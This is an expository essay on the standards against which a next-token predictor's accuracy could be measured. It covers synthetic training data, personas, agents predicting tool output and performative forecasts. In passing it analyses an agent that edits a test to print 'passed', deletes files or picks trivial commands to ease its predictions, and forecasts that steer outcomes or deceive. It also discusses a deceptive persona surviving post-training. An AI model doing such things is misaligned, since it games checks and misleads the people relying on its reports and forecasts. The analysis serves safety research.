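In the top row, the model ends up certain of one word. A 1% share of fresh human text removes about 95% of that error. If the number of tokens also grows without limit from round to round, any constant share of fresh text brings the error down to zero. Keeping the original human text without adding more is less effective. With the same number of new tokens each round, it limits the long-run error to at most 2.6 times that of the first model, but can't bring it close to zero. Real models generalise across prefixes, which this one can't do, so the exact multiples won't apply to them.

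Training on generated data can have outcomes other than decline. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* predicts that generations of very simple networks can settle on a stable, structured dataset, though it leaves more realistic networks to future work.

Some synthetic text even helps. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion weights. When a third of the training text consisted of web pages rephrased by another model, models with large data budgets reached the same loss on held-out text five to ten times faster than with web pages alone. Training only on synthetic textbooks, which a model wrote from keywords, gave a notably higher loss. The rephrased pages probably did better because their content still came from the original web pages. Kang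 and colleagues tested only one round of training, so a slow decline over many generations remains possible. Their results do show that a corpus can become less like what people wrote and still make a model better at predicting human writing.

In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) analysed 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that developers often use for training. After correcting for detector errors, they estimate that 24% of pages with enough text to analyse contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share had risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025. It was 33% for pages only in English and 17% for pages without any English, and it ranged from about 6% on .gov and .edu sites to 30% on .com sites.

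These figures count pages, including those that a person wrote and a model only edited. Developers also filter what they download, so the share of machine-written tokens in a training corpus could be quite different. If 24% of the tokens in every round came from the previous model and the rest were fresh human text, the long-run error under Bakshi and Chakraborty's formula would be only about 6% above that of the first model.

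The share of training text written by people varies widely between prefixes, which an average doesn't show. People wrote most of what follows "The weather today is", but probably almost none of what follows "As an AI language model, I". After the second prefix, accuracy against the corpus would mostly measure how well a predictor matches the output of earlier models.

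## If accuracy is measured against human text

The standard for a predictor's accuracy could also be human text alone, excluding the output of other models. This could mean text that people will actually write, such as next year's newspapers, or the text that a person would have written after the model's current prefix, even if nobody ever writes it.

### Text that people will write

A future newspaper can provide an independent check on a model's prediction, much as tomorrow's weather does for a forecast. Suppose a user types the name of a newspaper, the date 3 May 2050 and the first words of a headline. If accuracy is measured against human text, the accurate prediction is whatever the paper prints that day.

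A model trained only on past documents may instead continue the headline as if it came from what *Conditioning Predictive Models* calls a counterfactual present, a version of today's world in which somebody wrote this text. The model's training data can include texts dated 2050, but people wrote all of them before the developers collected the data, so they are science fiction, forecasts and typing errors.

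Suppose that one in 10,000 documents from before the training cutoff is dated 2050. If the model starts with a one in 10,000 chance that a document really comes from 2050, a document with that date is about 50% likely to be genuine. If it starts with one in a million, the likelihood is about 1%. The training data can't show which starting figure is right, because they contain nothing from after the cutoff. One reason to take later documents seriously, given in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, is that a corpus already spans many dates and developers might well extend it with newer text. But a model could also learn a strict time limit, in which case no prompt would get it to predict the future.

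The same work, from January 2023, reports informal tests on OpenAI models of the time. When the researchers told GPT-3.5 to write from a future date, it tended to use "today" for its own present. They also asked a related model, text-davinci-002, whether newspaper excerpts were authentic. It often rejected an excerpt dated after 2022 that it had accepted with an earlier date, even when nothing else in the text indicated a particular year.

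The pattern was erratic, though. The model could reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same article dated 2100. It also accepted reports of Democratic success in the midterm elections in years without midterms, and of snow in New York in July. A model that misses these errors is probably not checking dates against detailed knowledge of the world, so its rejections are weak evidence that it treated future text as fiction. The researchers held that view only "weakly". They had also once used a future date instead of the words "ARC Technical Report" to get GPT-3.5 to attempt a solution to the alignment problem, but they dropped the example because the effect "wasn't clearly real".

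*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) tested which year models treat as the present. The researchers gave models prompts such as "In 1960 there", varying the year, and took the current year to be the first one at which "is", "are" and "will" together became more likely than "was" and "were". In 13 models trained only to predict text, this year was on average 0.85 years from the end of the training data.

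The researchers then used a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, to tell chat models that it was a different year, trying every year from 1900 to 2250. A small OLMo2 model, which they had fine-tuned with a prompt of this kind, named the right year 94.6% of the time, but its verb tenses matched that year only 1.7% of the time. When told it was 2058, it named that year but stopped using the past tense at 2030. Larger models didn't reliably do better. Two Qwen models with 9 billion and 27 billion weights always named the right year, but their tenses matched it in only 1.1% and 53.3% of cases.

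van Adrichem and colleagues did not test whether models consider future-dated text authentic. But a real article from 2058 would describe 2040 in the past tense. A model that writes "In 2040 there will be" under that date is writing from its own present, as the counterfactual-present account would lead us to expect.

Training could move the tenses further than instructions did. After the researchers fine-tuned the small model on conversations with every year moved forward by 18, its tenses implied that the present was 2040, one year short of the target. But when they moved the years forward by 200, its tenses still implied 2022.

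*Conditioning Predictive Models* suggests two ways to get real predictions of the future. Developers could train the model on documents in the order people wrote them, so that it always predicts text later than anything it has already seen. If the documents are close together in time, the model only practises predicting a short way ahead, but if the gaps are long, it gets few examples. Developers could also chain many one-day predictions together to reach 2050, but from the second day onwards the model would be working from newspapers it had written itself.

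Developers could also attach a date and a web address to every training document, between special markers. Anybody can type "3 May 2050" above a story, but only the developers write the labels, so a label is better evidence that the text is genuine. This works only if the labels in the training data are true. False labels used after training should do no harm if the model has learned to predict only the process that produced its training data. But *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (2021) points out that an article's publication date need not match the dates of the events in it. The model would also still have to extrapolate when given a 2050 label, since no training document would have one.

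A model that correctly predicts text from 2050 might not be predicting human text, because AI systems may write much of what appears then. Partly for that reason, *Conditioning Predictive Models* takes no side on whether it is better to predict the future or a counterfactual present. Predicting the present also has a drawback, because the model can then show only what somebody could plausibly write now, even if it is capable of more.

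### What a person would have written

Most prefixes that a model writes will never appear in any newspaper. We can still ask how a person would continue them, but the answer depends on who that person is and what they know. For example, a local historian would continue "The old bridge opened in 1932, and" differently from a tourist.

It also matters whether the person continuing the text wrote its opening or received it from somebody else. If 1932 is wrong, someone who wrote it by mistake will usually carry on as though it were right, while someone who takes over the text may correct it. Ordinary training mostly teaches a model to continue as the original writer would, because one person usually wrote the whole document.

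Developers can answer the hypothetical question by asking somebody. This is an established method in imitation learning, where a system learns a task by copying an expert. Recordings of a good driver don't show what to do when the learner's small errors have put the car half off the road. In DAgger, which Stéphane Ross and colleagues introduced in 2011, the learner drives and the expert says what to do in the situations the learner reaches. The developers add these answers to the training data, train again and repeat.

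For text, asking an expert for the next word would fix the problem that Huszár found in scheduled sampling, where the target could be "beer" after the model itself had written "hot". An expert who read "hot" would answer "tea", whatever the model predicted. Ordinary pretraining has no step in which a person is asked for the next word. Adding one would take a lot of human work, because a person has to supply a new answer for each new prefix.

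### Reading one's own words as evidence

A separate problem arises when an expert knows things that the learner doesn't. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. Somebody tells an expert where the prize is, and the expert opens that box. A model trains on recordings that show which box the expert opened and what was in it, but not what the expert had been told. It learns, correctly, that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize.

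When the model chooses for itself, it picks box 1 at random and then predicts a prize with certainty, because everyone who opened box 1 in the recordings knew it held the prize. The true chance is only 50%. Ortega and colleagues use the term self-delusion for this error, in which a model treats its own action as evidence about the world.

The same can happen when a model guesses a fact. Suppose that there are ten equally likely years in which the old bridge could have opened. Half of the people who write about the bridge know the year, and the other half pick one of the ten at random. A person would then write "1932" with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55 if it was the right year, and with probability 0.05 if it wasn't. So if a person has written "1932", the chance that it is right is

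(0.1 × 0.55) / (0.1 × 0.55 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 55%.

A model with no information about the bridge samples "1932" from the ten years. If it then treats that year as if a person had written it, its confidence in 1932 rises from 10% to 55%. If it is writing an online discussion and adds two more participants who independently give the same year, its confidence rises to 93% and then to 99%. The chance that 1932 is right is still 10%, because the model has gained no information about the bridge.

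Ortega and colleagues argue that a model should treat its own words as interventions (things it did) rather than as observations. In the calculation, this removes the 0.55 and the 0.05, which describe how people choose what to write, and leaves the probability at 10%. The model should still update in the usual way on other people's words, such as a user's reply that the bridge opened in 1931.

Whether the 55% is a mistake depends on what it is measured against. Of the documents in which a person wrote "1932" at this point, 55% have the right year, so a predictor that measures itself against a human author is correct to become more confident. It is wrong only if it should be predicting what a person would write after learning that the year was a guess. A loss-valuing predictor that measures itself against a human author could therefore invent a fact and build on it with growing confidence,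 while remaining accurate by its own standard.

Feedback from the world doesn't necessarily correct the error. Ortega and colleagues built a model of an expert playing five slot machines, the best of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert plays the best machine with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. If the model treats its own choice as the expert's, choosing a machine multiplies the odds that it is the best one, relative to any other machine, by six. If the machine then doesn't pay out, that should cut the odds to a third of their new value. The odds still end up twice what they were before the choice, so the model can become more confident in a machine after losing on it. In one of three simulated runs, it played the same wrong machine in 19 of 20 rounds, although the machine paid out only five times. In all three runs in which the model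 treated its choices as interventions, it ended up playing mostly the best machine.

Ortega and colleagues propose a procedure close to DAgger for training a model to avoid self-delusion. The model predicts the expert's action and then takes its own. The expert, who can see the hidden information, reveals what they would have done, and the log loss compares the model's prediction with that answer. DAgger prepares a learner for unfamiliar situations, so it helps less as the learner gets better at predicting the expert. But the bias from hidden information remains however well the model predicts.

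Recordings alone can't replace the expert. If the model opens box 2 in a case where the recorded expert opened box 1, the rest of the recording no longer matches what happened. Switching to a recording in which the expert opened box 2 doesn't help, because the prize was in box 2 there. More data of the same kind would have the same problem, so the developers have to add assumptions about what the expert knew.

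The prompt determines how much this matters for a language model. If a user pastes in an article that gives the opening date, little information remains hidden and the model's own words add almost nothing. The danger is greatest when the prompt is vague and nobody corrects the model.

### A character with no record

For the bridge, people could at least say how they would have continued. An AI assistant's reply is a stranger case, because no such assistant existed when developers first asked models to write one. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how Askell and colleagues did this in 2021. They gave a model fourteen example conversations in which an assistant behaved helpfully, then added a user's request and let the model write the next reply. The model was predicting what this character would say, but the examples were the only record of the character.

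In *the void*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2025) argues that this left the character badly underspecified, and that the main traits of today's assistants are either choices people made early on, perhaps without much thought, or details that models filled in. One commenter compares the task to co-writing a dialogue in which your character is an alien called a xyzzy. You might be told a lot about its planet and evolution and still have no idea what its favourite video games are, so you make something up and build on it.

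In nostalgebraist's view, telling the character that it is a next-token predictor makes the problem worse. The model then has to predict what it would itself say as a predictor. Any answer it gave about video games would be correct once it had given it, as with Bob's confidence about his jump.

Newer models do have a record of the assistant character, since the web now contains many conversations with earlier assistants. But earlier models made up most of that record, and it may not have settled what the character is like. In April 2026 nostalgebraist wrote that assistant personas seem increasingly incoherent, but based this only on "some subjective observations". According to Anthropic's web page *assistant axis*, even the people who shape the character "don't fully know" who it is.

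To explain how models fill the gap, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic propose that a model first learns to simulate many characters, from real people to fictional robots. Post-training, the further training that produces a chat model, then selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. If so, the closest thing to a referent would be how similar characters behave in human-written text.

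Some odd behaviour fits this well. Claude has written of "our ancestors" and "our biology" when explaining why humans crave sugar. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, it continued with "making paperclips", a standard example from stories about dangerous AI that post-training is very unlikely to have taught it. Lu and colleagues also found a direction in the internal activity of chat models that tracks how much a model behaves like the Assistant. The same direction exists before post-training, when it seems to represent helpful, professional human characters.

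Other behaviour fits the account less well. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the sum in its reasoning, answered that it was incorrect, and then apologised and said it was correct. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model was trying to portray a consistent character and failed. That may be true, but if every lapse counts as a failed portrayal, it is hard to say what behaviour would refute the account. Marks and colleagues are also unsure how completely the account explains what assistants do.

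In a comment on *the void*, Evan Hubinger makes a more basic objection, arguing that post-training matters far more than anything the model learned about characters beforehand. If there were only two possible characters, one good and one bad, Hubinger guesses that more online discussion of dangerous AI might shift the balance between them by a couple of bits. Two bits would multiply the odds of the bad character by four, say from 1 in 100 to 4 in 100. If post-training shifted the balance by 20 bits toward the good character, it would divide those odds by about a million.

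Another commenter replies that post-training can separate only characters that behave differently during post-training. If a good character and a deceptive one would give the same replies during it, the 20 bits count equally for both, and the odds between them stay where earlier training left them. An experiment by Tice and colleagues, which Marks and colleagues cite, partly supports this. Adding more descriptions of badly behaved AI to the early training data made the finished assistant behave worse, and adding descriptions of well-behaved AI made it behave better. So post-training did not erase the earlier influence, but the experiment doesn't show how large that influence is in a commercial model.

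Reinforcement learning also changes how a model writes a reply. A commenter describes a model that researchers rewarded until all its stories ended in wedding parties. That model no longer needs to infer from the text where the author is heading, because it can assume a wedding and prepare for it from the start. An assistant trained this way may likewise do little to infer what its character would say. The reward gives its replies a standard they lacked in 2021, but that standard is whether a reply is good, and a good reply need not match anything a person wrote or would have written.

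## If accuracy is measured against events in the world

Some text can be checked against facts no matter who writes it, such as a weather forecast, a claim about what a file contains or a guess at what a program will print. A predictor that values low loss could therefore measure its accuracy against events in the world. This gives it a standard independent of its own text, as long as its predictions don't affect the events.

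### Commands and their results

Language models often work as agents. The model writes a command, software runs it, and the result goes into the prefix before the model writes more. Suppose a user asks how many lines a file has:

| Text | Where it comes from | Independent answer for a prediction of it? |
|---|---|---|
| `wc -l sales.csv` | the model | No |
| `312 sales.csv` | the terminal | Yes |
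| "The file has 312 lines." | the model | No, but the file shows whether the sentence is true |

*VerlTool* (2025), which describes a system for training agents, uses "action tokens" for the tokens a model writes and "observation tokens" for those a tool returns. The model can compute probabilities for both. Suppose a command that checks the length of a file returns "312". If the model gave that token a probability of 2% before the command ran, its loss on the token is 3.91 nats, but its prediction had no effect on the file's length.

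The command can't be checked this way, because the software drew it from the model's own probabilities. If the model gave `wc`, which counts lines, a probability of 70%, nothing in the file makes that number too high or too low.

A model can also state a forecast in words. If it writes "There is a 70% chance of rain", the forecast is the 70% in the sentence, not the probability the model assigned to the token "70". A predictor that measured its own accuracy against the weather would need to use the stated 70%.

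### Training agents to predict results

Developers usually leave observation tokens out of the loss, which is called masking. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning, states the rule as "never train on tokens the model didn't write". *Selective Rollout* (2026) adds that including observation tokens in the loss destabilises training when a tool returns unexpected text.

The rule makes sense for reinforcement learning, which makes tokens from successful attempts more likely and tokens from failed attempts less likely. Treating "312" this way would in effect reward the model for the length of the file. But log loss on "312" is ordinary next-token training, and pretraining uses almost entirely tokens that the model didn't write. Since 2025, several groups have used tool results as targets this way.

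In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) started from recordings of experts doing tasks such as shopping for flights online. At each step, the model proposed alternatives to the expert's action, and software carried them out. The researchers first trained the model to predict the results, such as the error message after an invalid date, and then trained it on the experts' actions. Across eight environments, this worked better than training it only to imitate the experts.

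In *ECHO*, Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026) combined the two kinds of training. They kept the usual reinforcement learning loss on commands and added the log loss on terminal output, multiplied by 0.05. On a public set of 89 command-line tasks, a Qwen model with 8 billion weights trained this way solved 5.17% on the first attempt, compared with 2.70% after reinforcement learning alone. A model with 14 billion weights solved 10.79%, compared with 5.17% after reinforcement learning alone.

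They also tested the models' predictions on sessions in which a stronger model had chosen the commands. The smaller model's log loss on terminal output fell from 0.29 to 0.07 per token on tasks similar to its training tasks, and from 0.46 to 0.32 on less familiar ones. Because another model chose the commands, the improvement can't have come from picking commands with results that were easy to predict.

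Training a model to choose commands can make it worse at predicting their results. Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, trained models on 50,000 recorded terminal sessions. When the loss covered only the commands, the models predicted terminal output less well than before this training. Models trained with the loss on both commands and output at first did about as well on terminal tasks as those trained only on commands. After both versions had the same reinforcement learning, the smaller model (4 billion weights) trained on both solved 7.2% of tasks on a single attempt, against 5.6% for the version trained only on commands. The larger model (8 billion) trained on both solved fewer tasks than its commands-only version on a single attempt (11.0% against 12.3%), but more when given 16 attempts at each.

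A prediction can also be right about an event and wrong about its wording. If a terminal prints an arbitrary item number, a model that correctly predicts everything else still has a high loss on that number. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) trains models to reason about the next state and then predict it in words. The trained models described what would happen but left out details such as item numbers. When the next event was a customer's reply, they considered several plausible replies before choosing one.

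In *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction*, Cai, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly that a tool's output may omit the facts that matter most for the agent's next decision. They had the agent identify what it needed to understand before acting, then built training targets from relevant evidence in many sessions. They report that this works better than predicting the next observation.

### Choosing commands with easy results

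An agent's predictions don't affect what a given command prints, but the agent chooses the command. Suppose it can either print a file it has never read, with an expected loss of 100 nats on the contents, or run `echo done`, which prints "done" and has a loss close to zero. An agent that chose commands to minimize its loss on future results would run `echo done`. It might also delete the file, because every later attempt to read it would then return the same error message.

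A myopic predictor, which minimizes only the loss on its next token, would have no reason to choose a command because its result is easy to predict. The loss on the result comes after it writes the command, and by the time it predicts the result, the command is already fixed. If accuracy were measured against its own output instead, even a myopic predictor would make its next token certain.

A model that minimized only excess loss would choose different commands, but the incentive would remain. The output of a program that simulates a fair die has an entropy of ln 6, or 1.79 nats, per roll, but a model that gives each number a probability of one sixth has no excess loss. The contents of an unread file are already fixed, so all of the model's loss on them is excess loss, caused by not knowing them. The model could therefore roll dice freely but would avoid unread files, unless reading one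 helped it predict enough of what came later.

Shrivastava and colleagues saw something like this behaviour when they trained on tool results with a prediction loss weight of 0.2, four times their usual weight. Some runs collapsed into sessions whose terminal output was easy to predict but useless. They did not test the cause. Their prediction loss takes each session as given, so it doesn't reward the model for choosing commands with easily predicted results. A more likely explanation may be that the heavily weighted loss disrupted the model parameters used to write commands, and broken commands tend to produce the same few error messages.

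In another experiment, the researchers switched off the reward and trained a model for 100 steps only on predicting the results of its own commands. Its success rate rose by up to 3.8 percentage points on tasks like those it already knew. On two less familiar sets, it rose by 10.0 and 5.2 points, but only after they removed sessions with malformed commands. They warn that without this filter, the model may learn to predict its own failures. On a third set, the success rate fell by 3.9 points even with the filter.

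Zhang, Makhija and colleagues found that models trained to predict results kept more entropy in their commands during reinforcement learning, especially in file paths and command options. If prediction training had taught the models to seek results that are easy to predict, they would probably have used a narrower range of commands.

Researchers can also directly reward an agent for keeping its surroundings predictable. *SMiRL* (2019) describes an agent that receives larger rewards for reaching states similar to those it has already experienced. The agent may earn these rewards by doing nothing if its surroundings stay the same on their own, but if they keep changing, it has to learn skills that hold them steady.

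A tool's output is still only a report about the world. In the example of the diamond vault, a thief could steal the diamond and put a screen in front of the camera, and the picture would look the same. A programming agent could likewise edit a test so that it always prints "passed". This would make the agent's predictions more accurate if they are measured against the printed result, but not if they are measured against whether the program works.

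### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A terminal's output doesn't depend on the model's prediction of it, but people can read a forecast and act on it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that thinks an applicant is likely to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A prediction can also make its outcome less likely. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of a disease forecast that prompts public health measures and then looks wrong because the measures worked.

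Suppose a newspaper publishes a model's probability p that a shop will close this year, and customers and suppliers react in a way that makes the shop's chance of closing 0.2 + 0.6p. A published forecast of 0 then leads to a 20% chance of closing, and a forecast of 1 leads to an 80% chance. The only forecast that matches the chance it produces is 0.5, the solution to p = 0.2 + 0.6p.

The expected squared error is

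(0.2 + 0.6p)(1 − p)² + (0.8 − 0.6p)p² = 0.2 + 0.2p(1 − p).

| Announced probability | Actual chance | Expected squared error | Expected log loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 | infinite |
| 0.165 | 0.299 | 0.228 | 0.665 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.693 |
| 0.835 | 0.701 | 0.228 | 0.665 |
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.200 | infinite |

By squared error, the honest forecast of 0.5 is the worst announcement, and 0 and 1 tie for the best. If the forecaster announces 0, its own estimate of the chance that the shop closes is 20%, so the most accurate announcement is neither honest nor a fixed point. Log loss rules out 0 and 1, because the penalty is infinite if the shop does what the forecaster said was impossible. The best announcements are then about 0.165 and 0.835, but each is still 13 percentage points away from the chance it produces.

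This happens because the expected squared error is the sum of q(1 − q), which measures how uncertain the event is, and (p − q)², which measures how badly the forecast fits, where q is the actual chance. Announcing 0 instead of 0.5 raises the second part from 0 to 0.04 but lowers the first from 0.25 to 0.16. A forecaster scored only on fit would announce 0.5. In plain sampling, the chance equals p whatever p is, so every prediction fits.

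A consequence-blind forecaster would also approach 50% if it kept correcting itself. If it first announced 0%, it would find that the chance was 20% and announce that. The chance would then be 32%, then 39.2%, and so on. Each correction would shrink the distance from 50% by 40%.

Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if no other model has a lower loss on the outcomes that its use produces. They call it performatively optimal if no other model has a lower loss when each is scored on the outcomes its own use would produce. In the shop example, 0.5 is stable, while 0 and 1 are optimal for squared error. The 2025 survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* explains stability as calibration to the outcomes that predictions induce instead of to past data.

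The difference between the stable forecast and the forecast with the lowest squared error is often smaller. In one version of an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a biased coin's chance of heads is 0.6 + 0.2p, where p is the forecast. The stable forecast, which equals the chance it produces, is 75%. The forecast with the lowest squared error is 83%, which exaggerates the 77% chance it produces but is not extreme.

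"Performative Prediction" proves that repeated retraining converges quickly to a stable model if the loss function has a suitable shape and small changes in the model have only small effects on outcomes. Under similar conditions, stable and optimal models are close together. If any of the conditions for convergence fails, retraining may never settle. For example, suppose a warning that an event has probability p changes behaviour so strongly that the actual probability becomes 1 − p. A forecaster that started at 0 would alternate between 0 and 1 forever, although a forecast of 0.5 would match the actual probability.

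*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that forecasts that are multicalibrated on the outcomes they produce are also stable for standard losses such as squared error. Multicalibrated forecasts are calibrated within many overlapping groups as well as overall. So even a thorough check of a forecaster's record may not show that a different forecast would have led to a different outcome.

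### Can a better scoring rule restore honesty?

When forecasts don't affect the outcome, a strictly proper score gives an honest forecast the best expected score. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, prove that when forecasts do affect the outcome, every strictly proper score has cases with exactly one honest forecast in which a dishonest one scores better. If the effect of forecasts varies smoothly and is drawn at random from a broad enough range, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never honest, unless it lies at an extreme.

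How dishonest the best announcement can be depends partly on s, the most that the actual chance can change per unit of change in the announcement. With squared error and two outcomes, the best announcement p differs from the chance it produces by at most s times the distance between p and 0.5. For the coin, s is 0.2 and this limit is 0.067, which equals the actual gap. For the shop, s is 0.6 and the limit is 0.3, but the actual gap is 0.2.

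They derive a second bound, on the distance between the best forecast and the honest one, equal to the first bound times 1/(1 − s). For the shop, this bound is 0.75, which rules out nothing because no probability is more than 0.5 away from 0.5.

With two outcomes, a specially designed score can make the gap as small as we like, but it penalizes errors far more at some probabilities than at others. If s is 0.6 and we allow a gap of about 0.01, the score that Oesterheld and colleagues construct penalizes a small error near two thirds roughly 1,200 times as heavily as the same error near one half. They prove that every score that guarantees a gap this small has a similar problem. A model trained on such a score could be very good at predicting events with a probability of two thirds and poor at predicting coin tosses.

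With three or more outcomes, no proper score can make the gap between the best report and the actual probabilities arbitrarily small. The smallest gap a proper score can guarantee grows at least in proportion to s when s is small. This matters for language models, which choose among many thousands of tokens and can describe any number of outcomes. In simulations with five outcomes and squared error, the gap averaged 0.100. The simulations used randomly generated effects, so they don't show how large the gap would be for real forecasts.

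Even a guarantee of honesty would not settle which forecast to make when several are honest. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper that publishes the chance of a bank run, where readers withdraw their money if they expect others to. If the newspaper published 10%, 60% or 90%, the actual chance of a run would match the published figure. The expected squared errors are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09, so the 10% and 90% forecasts are equally accurate by this measure, although the choice between them matters to the bank's customers.

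Oesterheld and colleagues therefore also consider forecasters that keep correcting their forecasts, as the consequence-blind forecaster did for the shop, without optimising their effect on the outcome. If the forecasts settle, they settle on an honest one. Where the forecaster started determines which honest forecast it reaches, so accuracy no longer gives it a reason to prefer a bank run to a quiet year.

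### Predict-O-Matic and the stock market

Abram Demski's story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, part of the series *Partial Agency* (2019), is about these problems. A company builds a machine that can predict almost anything. An intern worries that several predictions might each come true if announced, so the machine will have to choose among them. A mathematician replies that its learning algorithm only moves its outputs towards what has already happened and doesn't search for self-fulfilling prophecies, so the outputs could just as easily cycle as settle on one. An economist compares the machine to a prediction market, whose traders can profit by causing events that nobody else expected.

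In the economist's comparison, competition between forecasters can reward surprise rather than predictability, because a trader earns nothing from a perfect forecast of an event that everyone else also foresees. Demski didn't intend any character to be completely right, and such a machine's behavior depends on how it learns.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* considers a model that predicts share prices. If investors act on its forecasts, a predicted fall can cause them to sell, which makes the price fall. A model that took this into account could choose the forecast easiest to fulfil. More generally, it might favour very stable futures. Since "live humans are harder to predict than dead ones", these futures need not be good.

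People might refuse to carry out plans that a forecast shows ending badly. But a model optimized to make its forecasts come true would then have an incentive to look for futures that only seem good to its readers. A forecast of a bad outcome also wouldn't always stop people from causing it. Shareholders may all prefer that the price not fall, but each is still better off selling before it does.

A far-sighted forecaster could also influence which questions people ask it later, or how many. For example, it could try to get more questions about the weather in deserts. It could do this even if it answered every question with perfect honesty.

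### An answer that nobody reads

In Stuart Armstrong's counterfactual oracle design, the oracle (an AI system that only answers questions) has no reason to influence the outcome it predicts. After it answers, a random draw decides whether people read the answer. Usually they do, and the oracle receives no score. Occasionally nobody reads it, and the oracle receives a score once the outcome is known.

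Suppose the shop has a 30% chance of closing if nobody sees a forecast, and the draw hides the answer 1% of the time. The oracle's answer can affect its score only in those hidden cases, where the chance is 30% whatever the answer, so 30% is its best answer under any strictly proper score. But when the newspaper publishes 30%, the chance becomes 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 38%, so the forecast is too low for the people who read it.

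*Conditioning Predictive Models* suggests a version for language models. Developers could prompt a model to predict a world in which people had promised to read its output only if a random draw came out a certain way, and it hadn't. If the prompt gave no reason why people were ignoring a powerful predictor, the model might infer that a hostile AI had taken over. The draw reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it, because the model might infer that somebody had tampered with the draw.

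Other predictors cause a more serious problem. Suppose a rival model can work out the oracle's answer, and the newspaper publishes the rival's answer on days when the oracle's stays hidden. If the oracle's answer is p, the shop's chance of closing is then 0.2 + 0.6p even when nobody reads the oracle. Under squared error, the oracle again gets a better expected score by announcing 0 or 1 than by giving an honest probability.

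This can happen even if the rival never studies the oracle. If developers trained the two models in similar ways, the oracle could treat its own answer as evidence of the rival's answer, like the predictor whose near-copy wrote part of its corpus. *Conditioning Predictive Models* concludes that having people ignore one model's output is probably not enough, and that the predicted world would have to contain no powerful AI systems.

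### Forecasts about actions nobody takes

People often want forecasts so they can choose what to do. In a decision market, traders bet on what would happen under each possible action, and the decision-maker then takes the action with the best forecast. The outcome settles only the bets on that action.

Suppose a company can launch product A, which has a 50% chance of success, or product B, which has a 10% chance. It asks one expert for both probabilities, launches the product with the higher one, and scores the expert by squared error on that product. An honest expert reports 50% and 10%, the company launches A, and the expected error is 0.25. If the expert instead reports 0% for A and 10% for B, the company launches B, so the expected error falls to 0.09 and the company never tests the false forecast for A.

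*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) reviews the responses to this problem. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that a decision-maker can't generally rely on such forecasts to find the best action. Chen and colleagues showed the following year that the expert does best by being honest if the decision-maker takes every action with some probability and adjusts the scores to make up for the rarity of some actions. If the company launches A only 1% of the time, it has to multiply the expert's error on A by 100, so that the expected penalty for a false forecast of A is the same as if it always launched A. But the company must sometimes launch a product it expects to fail.

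Oesterheld and Conitzer proposed in 2020 that the expert recommend an action and receive a reward proportional to how well it turns out. This gives the expert a reason to pick the best action, but it no longer rewards accurate forecasts. *Joint Scoring Rules* instead has several predictors compete, with each gaining only what the others lose. Steering the company towards a product that is easy to forecast lowers everyone's error, so it gives no predictor an advantage.

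An agent that predicts the results of several commands before running one of them is in much the same position as the expert. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model that had to repair a mail server. In its reasoning, the model predicted that changing the routing settings alone would fail because the server rejects unknown recipients before it checks the routing, so it changed the recipient settings. An earlier version of the model got this order wrong and ran out of time.

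The researchers measured accuracy by comparing predicted responses with what the environment returned after the model acted. But if a model doesn't run a command because of a prediction, the environment returns nothing to compare the prediction with. A predictor could therefore protect its accuracy record by rejecting every command with an uncertain result, since those predictions would never be counted as wrong. Developers can often check such predictions by running the rejected commands too, much as software in *Agent Learning via Early Experience* ran the alternatives to each expert's action.

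## Which measure of accuracy training would instil

A loss-valuing predictor could measure its accuracy against its own output, its training data, human text or events in the world. Training can directly favour one of these measures only if the measures reward different predictions during training.

| Accuracy measured against | Pretraining on human text | Free sampling | An agent using tools |
|---|---|---|---|
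| Whatever token comes next, including the model's own | Match the frequencies in the text | Any prediction fits, and certainty has the lowest loss | Any prediction of a command fits, but predicted results must match what the tool returns |
| The training data | Match the frequencies in the text | Match how the data would continue the prefix | Match how a session in the data would continue, even if the real tool returns something else |
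| Human text | Match the frequencies in the text | Match what a person would write next | Match the command a person would write, with no standard for the tool's output |
| Events in the world | Match the frequencies in the text | No standard for the words, only for the claims they make | No standard for the command, but predicted results must match what happens |

After "The weather today is", all four measures give the best score to 60% "sunny", 30% "rainy" and 10% "odd", though two of them need careful wording to do so. A predictor scored only on tokens it had sampled itself would have no score during pretraining, so the table counts whichever token comes next, whether it comes from a document, as in pretraining, or from the model, as in free sampling. Similarly, pretraining scores predictions of which word somebody wrote, whether or not the sentence was true. Suppose a fifth of the documents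 name Sydney as the capital of Australia and the rest name Canberra. A predictor that followed the facts and gave "Canberra" 99% would have an average loss of 0.93 nats, compared with 0.50 for one that matched the documents, so pretraining would discourage the factual prediction.

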